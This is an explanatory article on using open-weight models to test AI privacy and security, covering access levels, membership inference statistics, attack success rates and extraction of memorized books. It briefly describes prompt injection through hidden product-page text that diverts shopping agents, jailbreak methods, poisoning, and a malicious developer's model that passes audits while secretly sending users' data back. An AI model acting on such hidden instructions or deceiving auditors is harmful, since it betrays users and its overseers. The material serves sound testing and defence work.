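# Using Open Model Weights to Test the Privacy and Security of AI Systems

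## Model weights and what access to them allows

A language model is a program that predicts text. Nearly everything it has learned is stored in its weights, usually billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and offer the model through a closed API, a service that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Others, including Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, publish the weights, so anyone with a suitable computer can run the model, examine its internal workings and train it further. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model, even if its developer has not published the training data and code.

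Privacy and security researchers test open-weight models to see whether a model reveals personal details from its training text, whether instructions hidden in a web page can divert it from its task, whether its refusals survive further training, and whether a downloaded copy contains hidden behaviour. Some of these tests need only a chat window, but others need quantities that exist only inside the running model.

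### From text to next-token probabilities

A tokenizer first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by tables of weights and mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. After the last layer the model produces one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

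pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

Strictly speaking, a language model computes only this distribution over possible next tokens. Writing a reply also requires decoding, in which software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The software may always pick the most likely token, or it may sample from the distribution, with a setting called temperature that makes unlikely tokens more or less frequent. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, give undisclosed decoding as one reason that text from a closed service is weak evidence about the model behind it.

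With the full distribution, a tester can score any text, including text the model would almost never write unprompted. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A ten-token string has a probability of about 0.35 if each token has probability 0.9, and one in ten billion if each has probability 0.1. Researchers usually work with the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities, called the loss, which is 0.11 in the first case and 2.3 in the second. A low loss on somebody's address is a reason to suspect that the address was in the training data, though an address that is easy to guess can also have a low loss.

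### Activations, gradients and fine-tuning

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model's layers produce while processing an input. They change with each input, while the weights stay the same. A tester who can read activations can look for a pattern that accompanies refusals, for example. If the tester can also overwrite them, they can check whether changing that pattern stops the refusals.

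A gradient gives the direction and rate at which a chosen measure changes when something else changes slightly. Suppose the measure is the loss on one sentence, and its gradient with respect to a certain weight is 0.5. Lowering that weight by 0.005 should then lower the loss by about 0.0025. Training repeats this calculation for all the weights at once, over a great many texts:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

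Testers also compute gradients with respect to the input. These indicate which changes to a prompt or an image would make a chosen output more likely, so attacks can use them instead of guessing. Computing gradients requires the model's weights and activations, so testers cannot do it through a service that returns only text.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data. Full fine-tuning takes a lot of memory. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the requirement at 3.25 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. That is about eight times the memory needed to load the model at one byte per weight.

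LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the common alternative that needs fewer computing resources. It leaves an original table of weights, W, unchanged and trains two thin tables, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. The added tables are stored in a small separate file, and a tester can remove them to restore the original model.

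### Levels of access

The usual names for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as designing inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as token probabilities. With white-box access, testers have full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune it. The paper also defines outside-the-box access, which is access to information about how the developer built the model, such as training data, code and internal test results. A provider can let outside testers run white-box procedures on its own servers without letting them copy the weights.

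Some sources use these terms differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical grey-box investigator is a company that deploys someone else's model. It has the logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but cannot see the model's internals. Anyone judging a "grey-box" result therefore needs to check what the tester could see. The table below divides the levels of access more finely.

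| Access | Observe | Change | Repeat | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Replies from the whole service | The prompt | Unreliably, since the provider may update the service unannounced | Transcripts |
| API returning text | Replies, in large numbers | The prompt and some settings | Until the provider alters or retires the version | Transcripts |
| API returning token probabilities | Also the probability of the chosen token and a few alternatives | The same | The same | Transcripts and probabilities |
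| API with fine-tuning | Replies from the tuned model, and a few training statistics | Also the training examples and a few training settings | While the provider offers both the feature and the base model | The examples and transcripts, without the tuned weights |
| Downloaded weights | The full distribution, activations and gradients | Inputs, decoding, activations and weights | As long as the files and a suitable computer last | The model and every altered copy |
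| Weights, data and training code | Also the training text, and often intermediate versions of the model | Also the data and the training procedure | The same, plus retraining, which gives similar but not identical weights | Everything published |

The kinds of access in the middle rows have become less available. In July 2025 Google's Gemini API began returning the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented this feature to developers as a view into the model's choices. Later, in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt complained that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities, and was told that this was intended for all 3.X models.

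OpenAI's newer models have similar restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave token probabilities and temperature out of any request that has reasoning (working steps before the answer) switched on. Developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Even when an API returns probabilities, they are for tokens the model ranked highly. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both long retired, that gives the probability of a token the user picks, which a privacy tester needs in order to score a particular record.

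OpenAI is also phasing out fine-tuning through its API. It closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organizations on May 7, 2026, and its remaining customers can start no new jobs from January 6, 2027. It is also scheduled to retire GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity beyond those dates, but nobody else will be able to rerun published tests on these models.

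A hosted model can also change while it is still available. Michaelov and colleagues cite a prime-number recognition test on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. A downloaded file does not change, but results can still vary with the hardware, the software version and any rounding of the weights to save memory, so a careful tester records all of these and stores a copy of the file.

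A closed service also runs the model with other software. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes classifiers that check for cyber and biology misuse as the model generates output and can pause or block that output. A tester who counts blocked requests through that API measures the model and the classifiers together. Hidden system prompts also prevent the tester from measuring the model alone. With downloaded weights, the tester can run the model by itself and then add one component at a time.

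*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box testing, because its results reflect how the deployed system behaves. A single bad output from a live service proves that the service can fail in that way, whatever the cause. A tester generally needs more than that output to explain the failure or estimate how often it will recur.

Downloading a model is free, but running it may require expensive hardware. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that even at reduced precision, Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 in total. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and can run on a personal computer. Much published testing uses models closer to the smaller size, which affects how far the results apply to the largest systems.

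### Open-weight and fully open models

Published weights reveal little about the text they were trained on. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the weights, the data from every stage of training, and the pipeline separately. The pipeline is the code and documentation for preparing the data and training the model. A model is fully open when all three are public.

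As of October 2026, they list Llama 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Gemma 4 and Mistral Large 3 as open in weights only. Their fully open examples include OLMo from the research institute Ai2, EleutherAI's Pythia, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. A few models fall in between, such as Zyphra's Zamba2, which comes with its data but not its pipeline, and Spain's ALIA, which comes with its pipeline but not its data.

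Training data matters most for a privacy test. If a model outputs a phone number, a tester with the training text can search for it and learn whether the model copied it or made it up. With weights alone, the tester has to infer the answer. However, even a "fully open" model may not come with all of its training data. Zingg and colleagues count a model as fully open if its developer publishes most of the data, and they note that a small part of SmolLM3's data and some of Nemotron 3's is missing. Some developers publish lists of web addresses instead of the text, and the pages at those addresses can change or vanish. So finding a record in the published data is good evidence that the developer trained on it, but failing to find it is weaker evidence that the developer did not.

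Outsiders also have no practical way to confirm that a large model's weights came from the data published with them. Training is random enough that a second run on the same data produces different weights, and few organizations could afford a second run anyway. Methods for verifying training have worked on models with about a billion weights but do not yet scale to the largest ones. Testers who assume that a model was trained on its published dataset are therefore trusting its developer. People disagree about whether this much openness makes a model more secure.

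### The controls under test

Most of the tests check a control, which is a measure meant to prevent a leak or an abuse. Privacy controls protect the people and organizations whose information is in the training data.

- **Filtering** removes personal or otherwise sensitive text before training. Zingg and colleagues call the available methods imperfect, and add that a model can sometimes infer sensitive facts from text that looks harmless.
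- **Deletion**, which researchers often call unlearning, alters a trained model so that it no longer reproduces particular material. Its appeal is that it avoids the cost of training again from scratch.
- **Differentially private training** puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result. The usual method caps each record's contribution to the gradient and then adds random noise.

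Security controls protect users and third parties against misuse and deception.

- **Refusal training** fine-tunes a model to decline harmful requests.
- **Injection defences** are meant to stop a model from following instructions hidden in material it processes. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a vendor whose product page contains concealed text that makes shopping agents buy a dearer item.
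- **Provenance checks** establish where a model file came from. The simplest compares the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody altered the file after the developer computed the fingerprint. It cannot show that the original was free of hidden behaviour.

The access a tester needs depends on where the control is implemented. Refusal training changes the model's weights. A tester can use a chat window to check whether the model refuses a request, but must be able to retrain it to find out whether the refusals survive further training. An output filter is separate software, and a person running downloaded weights can leave it out. Testers therefore can't evaluate a company's filter by testing the model alone, and they may learn little about the underlying model from testing the company's service.

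### How researchers have used open weights

The best count of what researchers do with this access is in *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, October 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. It covers eight families of open-weight models, chosen mainly for their popularity and performance: GPT-2, Llama-2, Llama-3, Falcon, Mistral, Phi-3, Qwen and Qwen-1.5. For each family, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles took up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. They excluded papers that only mentioned a model and those that only prompted one, because a closed model would have worked as well for prompting. This left 258 of 557 papers, or 242 without duplicates.

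For comparison, they reviewed 195 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3 and found 129 that used the models. All 129 used prompting and none used fine-tuning. Because they knew that some APIs allowed fine-tuning, they searched for examples and added eight papers on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. That brought the closed-model sample to 137 papers, 135 of them unique.

They sorted their findings into eight uses. The shares below are percentages of the 258 open-model papers and add up to more than 100% because many papers fall under several uses.

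| Use | What it involves | Share of open-model papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapting a model to a task or field | 67% |
| Examination | Analysing weights, activations or other internals | 27% |
| Compression | Shrinking a model so that it runs more cheaply | 27% |
| Modification | Other changes to the model or its workings | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Broadening general knowledge with large amounts of text | 8% |
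| Combination | Merging models, or joining text and image models | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measuring models on particular machines | 1% |
| Prompting | Sending inputs and studying outputs | Not counted |

The 67% covers only research that needed the weights, because Miller and colleagues had already removed papers that only prompted an open model. The share among all research on open models must be lower. The closed-model result is more informative because no such filter shaped it. Researchers could use GPT-4 or Claude 3 in any way the provider allowed, yet they only prompted the models. The APIs gave them few other options. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted a 512-megabyte file and a few settings, and reported little more than loss and accuracy.

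The study is at best a rough guide to security testing. Its papers date from 2019 to 2024 and come from any field, mostly computer science and AI, and many aim to improve models' performance in medicine, chemistry or Chinese. Some do cover security. One team used white-box access to craft images that controlled a model's output more than 80% of the time, and another edited particular layers of Llama-2 and Mistral models to make them harder to jailbreak, or prompt into answering requests they would normally refuse. None of the eight families has public pretraining data, so the counts leave out research that depends on fully open models, including privacy tests that check a model's output against its training text.

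## Choosing the claim, the model and the measure for a test

A testable claim specifies what is to be protected, the adversary, the adversary's access and budget, and the result that would refute the claim. "Is this model private?" is too vague to test, because a model may reveal nothing about a patient to a stranger but reveal a diagnosis to someone who has half the medical record. The table gives two invented examples. In one, a hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model on its cancer patients' notes. In the other, a company builds a shopping agent on an open-weight model.

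| Part of the claim | Hospital model | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Protected thing | Whether a named person was a cancer patient there | The user's choice of product |
| Adversary | A stranger who can query the model | A vendor who writes one product page |
| Access and knowledge | Token probabilities, plus the person's age, sex and symptoms | The text of the page, plus a downloaded copy of the model |
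| Budget | 1,000 queries per person | 300 different hidden instructions, one try each |
| Refuting result | The attack flags more than 1 in 100 patients while wrongly flagging at most 1 in 1,000 other people | The agent buys the vendor's item against the user's wishes in more than 1% of attempts |

The adversary's prior knowledge matters as much as their access to the model. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) therefore rates a leak by how much the adversary must already know about the patient and how sensitive the leaked information is. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) uses prior knowledge to set a pass criterion for models of health records. To pass, a prompt that reveals that a patient was in the training data must not contain anything that singles out one person, such as a unique diagnosis.

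Membership in a training set is only sometimes worth keeping secret. Learning that a public web page was in a general web crawl may harm nobody. But *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that predicts how well cancer immunotherapy will work, and membership in its training set reveals that a person has cancer. The *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) accepts that membership can be sensitive in itself in such a context, but argues that inferring anything more about a person requires near-perfect precision and conditions that real datasets often don't meet.

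### Four adversaries

Zingg and colleagues, the ETH Zurich group, sort adversaries by their position in a model's life.

- A **malicious user** influences the model only through its inputs. This group includes people who try to get round refusals, and people who hide instructions in a page that somebody else's agent will read. Most tests for leaked training data also assume this adversary.
- An **outside poisoner** posts material where developers are likely to collect training data, or republishes an altered model under its original name. Someone who posts material controls only a small part of the data and does not know whether a developer will collect it.
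- An **insider** works for the developer and can change data, code or weights, but must get past code reviews, data audits and pre-release tests.
- A **malicious developer** controls the whole process and wants a model that passes audits while acting against its users, for example by secretly sending their data back.

A claim about "malicious users" should specify whether those users have access to an API or to the weights. A malicious user in this scheme works only through inputs, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can also compute gradients and retrain the model. Zingg and colleagues themselves say that when checking an open model, developers should assume that adversaries will tamper with it.

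The evidence a test needs also depends on the adversary. A matching file hash, for example, rules out a copy altered by an outside poisoner but not tampering by an insider or a malicious developer.

### Which model to test

A claim about training records usually calls for a fully open model, because the tester must know which records were in the data. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights. They repeated a late stage of its training with extra documents inserted, choosing one at random from each of 7,814 matched pairs. To check that the documents meant to be new were not already in the training data, they searched 8.3 tebibytes of published data for shared passages of 40 words or more, and replaced 156 candidates. Nobody outside Meta or Alibaba could search the training data of Llama 4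 or Qwen 3 in this way.

To test a claim about a product, researchers need the checkpoint it runs, meaning the exact saved version of its weights. If a company has fine-tuned a public model or rounded its weights, a failure in the original is a reason to test the company's version, but does not show that the company's version fails.

The tester must also choose between a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model, which has been trained further to follow requests and usually to refuse some of them. Testing claims about refusals requires the tuned model. For claims about training data, either model may work. When Banaei and colleagues put their model through OLMo's full post-training, 89% of the average effect of inserting a document remained, as did 74% of the attack's advantage over guessing. To keep the numbers comparable, they scored plain document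 text both times, without the formatting that marks turns in a chat. Testing only the base model would have somewhat overstated how much the finished model leaks.

Some privacy tests require training a model hundreds of times, which takes little enough compute to be practical with small models, but testing only small models can understate the risk. Knolle and colleagues trained several kinds of image model on a dermatology dataset and counted the patients whose presence in the training data an attack could detect almost perfectly. They found none with the smallest model, about 1 in 10,000 with a larger one, and 1 in 1,000 with a vision transformer. When they gave the same type of transformer larger images, the share rose to 1 in 10. Model size was therefore not the only cause, but finding no leakage in a small model does not limit how much a larger one could leak. Where a developer publishes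 several sizes, a tester can run a test that needs little compute on each and see whether leakage rises or falls with size.

### What to record and what to isolate

Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to note where and when they downloaded a model. The file's hash identifies the weights exactly. The tokenizer version needs recording too, because another version may split the same string into different tokens, giving the model a different sequence to score. Banaei and colleagues avoided this problem by storing the token IDs for every document instead of tokenizing the text again.

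Numerical precision can change a model's output even under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token instead of sampling at random. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares the output of the same models on the same hardware in two common 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and the task. With one 3-billion-weight Qwen model, the answers to 19% of school mathematics problems changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The difference starts when the top two tokens are nearly tied and rounding changes which one ranks first. Once one token differs, the rest of the reply often does too.

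*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports similar changes when the type of graphics processor, the number of processors or the batch size varies. The batch size is how many inputs the machine processes together. Using 32-bit numbers greatly reduces the problem, at a higher cost in memory and time. A usable record therefore lists:

- the model's source, download date and file hash;
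- the tokenizer version, system prompt and chat formatting;
- the number format and any rounding of the weights;
- the decoding method, temperature, random seed and maximum length;
- the hardware, batch size and software versions.

Downloaded weights let a tester score private records without sending them to a provider. The tester should still keep the records on a restricted machine without internet access, and use invented records where they are adequate. Logs, outputs and models fine-tuned on the records, including small LoRA files, can contain the same private text and need the same protection. When the test involves an agent, dummy accounts and an isolated network stop a successful attack from spending real money or sending real email.

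### True positives, false positives and averages

A membership test gives each record a score and flags the records above some threshold. Two rates describe its errors:

true positive rate = members flagged / all members

false positive rate = non-members flagged / all non-members

Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The ROC curve plots one against the other at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

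A test can have an AUC well above 0.5 and still be poor at identifying particular records. Banaei and colleagues compared each document's probability under their retrained model with its probability under the original model, which had not been trained on it. This test had an AUC of 0.767, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of non-members, it flagged only 3.8% of members.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, imagine an attack that always identifies a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else. Its accuracy is 0.001 × 100% + 0.999 × 50%, or 50.05%. An attack that has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user has the same accuracy but is useless. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

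Even that figure is an average over everyone in the data. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with an absurd defence that reveals whether one particular person was in the training data and nothing about anybody else. In a dataset of 50,000 people, no attack on it can have a true positive rate more than 0.002 percentage points above its false positive rate, so the defence looks excellent by the usual measures even though one person has no privacy.

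They found a milder version of this in a real image classifier. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack identified 4% of all members, but it identified the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. Measuring each image separately required training 20,000 models. They got close to the worst case with only 64 models by planting 500 deliberately mislabelled images as canaries.

Knolle and colleagues found that, in seven clinical datasets, attacks that looked little better than guessing overall were nearly perfect against a few patients. Risk also varied between groups. In an emergency-department dataset, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared 126% more often among the most exposed 1% of records than in the dataset as a whole. The models tested were diagnostic classifiers, so these figures do not carry over to language models, but average results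 can hide high risks to individuals there too.

A single threshold for all records can hide differences too. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a threshold gives different people different false positive rates, which can change which of two defences looks more private. Banaei and colleagues saw how much the threshold mattered when they set a separate one for each type of document. At a 1% false positive rate, their test detected 52% of posts from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of full-length scientific papers.

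Jälkö and colleagues also describe an error that exaggerates leakage. Testers often train their comparison models on random halves of one fixed dataset. Because the halves overlap, the models vary less than models trained on fresh data would, which makes members look easier to separate from non-members. If all the variation came from the choice of data, a true AUC of 0.84 would appear as 0.92.

### How often an accusation is right

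Neither error rate gives the chance that a flagged record really was in the training data. That chance, called precision, also depends on how common members are among the records tested:

precision = (true positive rate × share of members) / (true positive rate × share of members + false positive rate × share of non-members)

Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 1%, and a tester applies it to 10,000 people, of whom 1% are members. It flags 20 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so only about 17% of the 119 people flagged are members. If half the people were members, about 95% of those flagged would be members. To reach 95% precision in the original population, the test would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% at the same true positive rate.

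Many experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes a test look more precise than it would be if members were rarer. Banaei and colleagues calculated that their own test's precision was 79% when half the documents were members, 17% when 5% were, and 0.8% when 0.2% were. A tester who wants to accuse a developer of using a particular document must therefore justify an estimate of the share of members as well as the error rates.

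### Attack success rates

Security tests usually report an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is normally the share of goals an attacker reaches, rather than the share of attempts that work, and that some experiments allow many attempts at each goal. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 1%, 392 attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success.

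Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival, but they took the best of 392 responses for their own and a single response for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much repetition alone can raise the success rate. They gave a Llama 2 chat model 160 unmodified requests 50 times each, at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. Some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so the figure also reflects a poor choice of requests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing the number of attempts before the test and reporting both per-attempt and cumulative success.

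The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded, often another language model, makes errors. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time against each of two models. If the judge recognizes 90% of the successes against the first model and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, the measured rate is 60%. If the figures for the second model are 76% and 16%, the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks safer, even though the judge is 80% accurate on both. In *When Scanners Lie* (2026), the measured success of one family of jailbreaks ranged from 65.7% to 92.3% depending on the judge. Testers can check for these errors by having people label a sample of replies from each model and comparing their labels with the judge's.

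### What zero successes allow

If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate may still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which 100 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03

The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 3%. Medical researchers estimate this upper limit as 3/n, the "rule of three", when no patient in a trial of n people has a given side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30 and warns that seeing no events does not show that a treatment is harmless. At a 3% success rate, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would succeed about 300 times. Showing that the shopping agent meets its 1% limit takes about 300 attempts without a success, and a 0.1% limit takes about 3,000. The rule also applies to false positives,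 so a membership test that flags none of 100 non-members could still have a false positive rate of 3%.

The attempts also have to be independent. Running one prompt 100 times with greedy decoding on the same set-up is really one attempt. Rewordings of the same idea tend to fail together, and survey statisticians have a rough correction for such clusters:

effective attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of attempts per cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. If a test tries ten wordings of each of ten ideas and the correlation is 0.5, its 100 attempts give as much information as about 18 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 3% to about 15%.

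The limit applies only to the attack, model and settings that the tester used. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, may do far better. When Aerni and colleagues adapted their attacks to five privacy defences and aimed them at the most vulnerable records, they found about ten times as much leakage as the standard evaluation had.

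## Testing whether a model reproduces its training data

A model has memorized a passage if its weights encode that specific text, which leads the model to give the passage an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output the memorized text. Testers use nearly the same procedure to look for both, but a model can memorize far more than anyone could extract by prompting it.

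### The standard procedure

The test starts with a passage that the tester knows or suspects was in the training data.

1. Take 100 consecutive tokens, which is roughly 75 English words.
2. Split them into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix.
3. Give the model the prefix.
4. Either generate 50 tokens and compare them with the real suffix, or calculate the probability that the model would produce that suffix.

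Most published tests generate one output per passage with greedy decoding and count only an exact match. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it gives only a yes or no for each passage. A model that would produce the suffix in one out of three sampled replies can fail the test because its most likely next token differs from the real one at a single position.

Calculating the probability avoids this problem and doesn't require generating any text. The tester feeds in all 100 tokens at once, and the software looks up the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Multiplying the 50 values for the suffix gives the chance of producing it exactly in one attempt. Researchers call this teacher forcing because the model predicts each token from the true text rather than from its own earlier output.

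Whether a model reproduces its training data depends on the decoding method. Many of the studies below use top-40 sampling, in which the software keeps the 40 most likely tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If any token of the real suffix falls outside the top 40, the whole suffix has probability zero.

A tester with a text-only API cannot do this calculation. They have to send the prefix many times and count how often the suffix comes back. If the suffix has a probability of 0.005, it appears once in 200 replies on average, but a tester who collects 200 replies has more than a one-in-three chance of never seeing it. Chat services are even harder to test this way because an instruction-tuned model tends to answer a fragment of text instead of continuing it.

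### How many tries a passage takes

The formula for repeated attacks, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance that a suffix with probability p appears at least once in n attempts. Solving for n gives the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen chance c:

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

*PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Meta that runs both versions of the test and applies this formula. The table shows the formula's results for a 50-token suffix if every token has the same probability.

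| Probability of each token | Probability of the suffix | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 4 |
| 0.98 | 0.36 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 38 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | about 580 |
| 0.80 | 0.000014 | about 210,000 |
| 0.50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 3 × 10¹⁵ |

A model that gives each token of a passage a probability of 0.90 predicts the text very well, but it needs about 80 times as many tries to reproduce the passage as a model at 0.98. A small sample of replies is therefore weak evidence about memorization. At 0.80 per token, a tester with a text-only API would almost certainly never see the passage, while a tester with the weights would get its exact probability from a single pass.

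### Books in open-weight models

The largest application of this method to individual works came out of the copyright lawsuits over AI training. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. The models included Meta's Llama and EleutherAI's Pythia, which are known to have been trained on Books3, and others from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and Microsoft. Half of the books were a random sample. The rest included works connected with the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Meta, and some popular and obscure titles.

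For each book, the researchers took a 100-token window and calculated the probability that the model would generate the second half, the suffix, given the first. They then moved the window forward ten characters and repeated the process to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 windows. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix. The study took more than 3,000 experiments and 394 days of graphics-processor time.

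Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books, but the exceptions were large, as two of the books show. The first is *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the plaintiffs.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
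| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Larger models and newer versions of Llama generally memorized more, but size explains only part of the variation. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49% of *The Alchemist* at the 0.1% threshold, while the similarly sized DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B covered 4% and 6%. An average over the whole collection would have hidden these differences. Only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, even though it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*.

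The result also depends on the length of the prefix. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. A model may therefore have memorized much more than a test with short prefixes shows.

They then checked whether the procedure would flag text that a model could not have memorized. They ran it on Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, and on the Llama models using books published in 2025. The only passages to reach the 0.1% threshold were copyright notices and widely copied quotations, which probably appeared elsewhere in the models' training data. In one of the 2025 novels, no other passage had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵.

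Coverage measures a book in pieces, and the prefix for each piece comes from the real text. To test whether a model could reproduce a whole book in one run, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and let it continue from its own output. They used beam search, a decoding method that keeps several promising continuations at once. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. It tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so their code inserted the next chapter heading. This was an extreme case, and most of the books they tested would not be reproduced this way. Researchers have since used other methods to extract long passages of books from commercial services.

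### Copies that are nearly exact

Exact matching misses a copy with one changed comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of continuing one passage exactly, but its greedy continuation differed slightly from the book, so the usual greedy test did not count the passage as extracted. Two close variants had probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%. An estimate of the risk of the passage leaking would include all three probabilities added together.

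Near-verbatim copying is hard to measure because each passage has so many variants. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, allowing up to two substitutions in a 50-token suffix gives more than a trillion possible texts. A tester could sample replies and count those that nearly match the passage, but reliably estimating a 0.1% probability takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

The method uses beam search to find the likely variants directly. Starting from the prefix, it extends each partial continuation with its 40 most likely next tokens at every step, then keeps the 20 most probable results. At the last step it returns all the candidates, up to 800, with their exact probabilities. The tester picks out those within a set number of edits of the real suffix, usually five inserted, deleted or substituted tokens, and adds up their probabilities. The total is a lower bound on the probability that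 the model produces a close variant, because the search may have discarded others. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

This works because nearly every token in a memorized passage must rank near the top of the model's predictions. A 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% can differ from the model's first choice at no more than nine steps.

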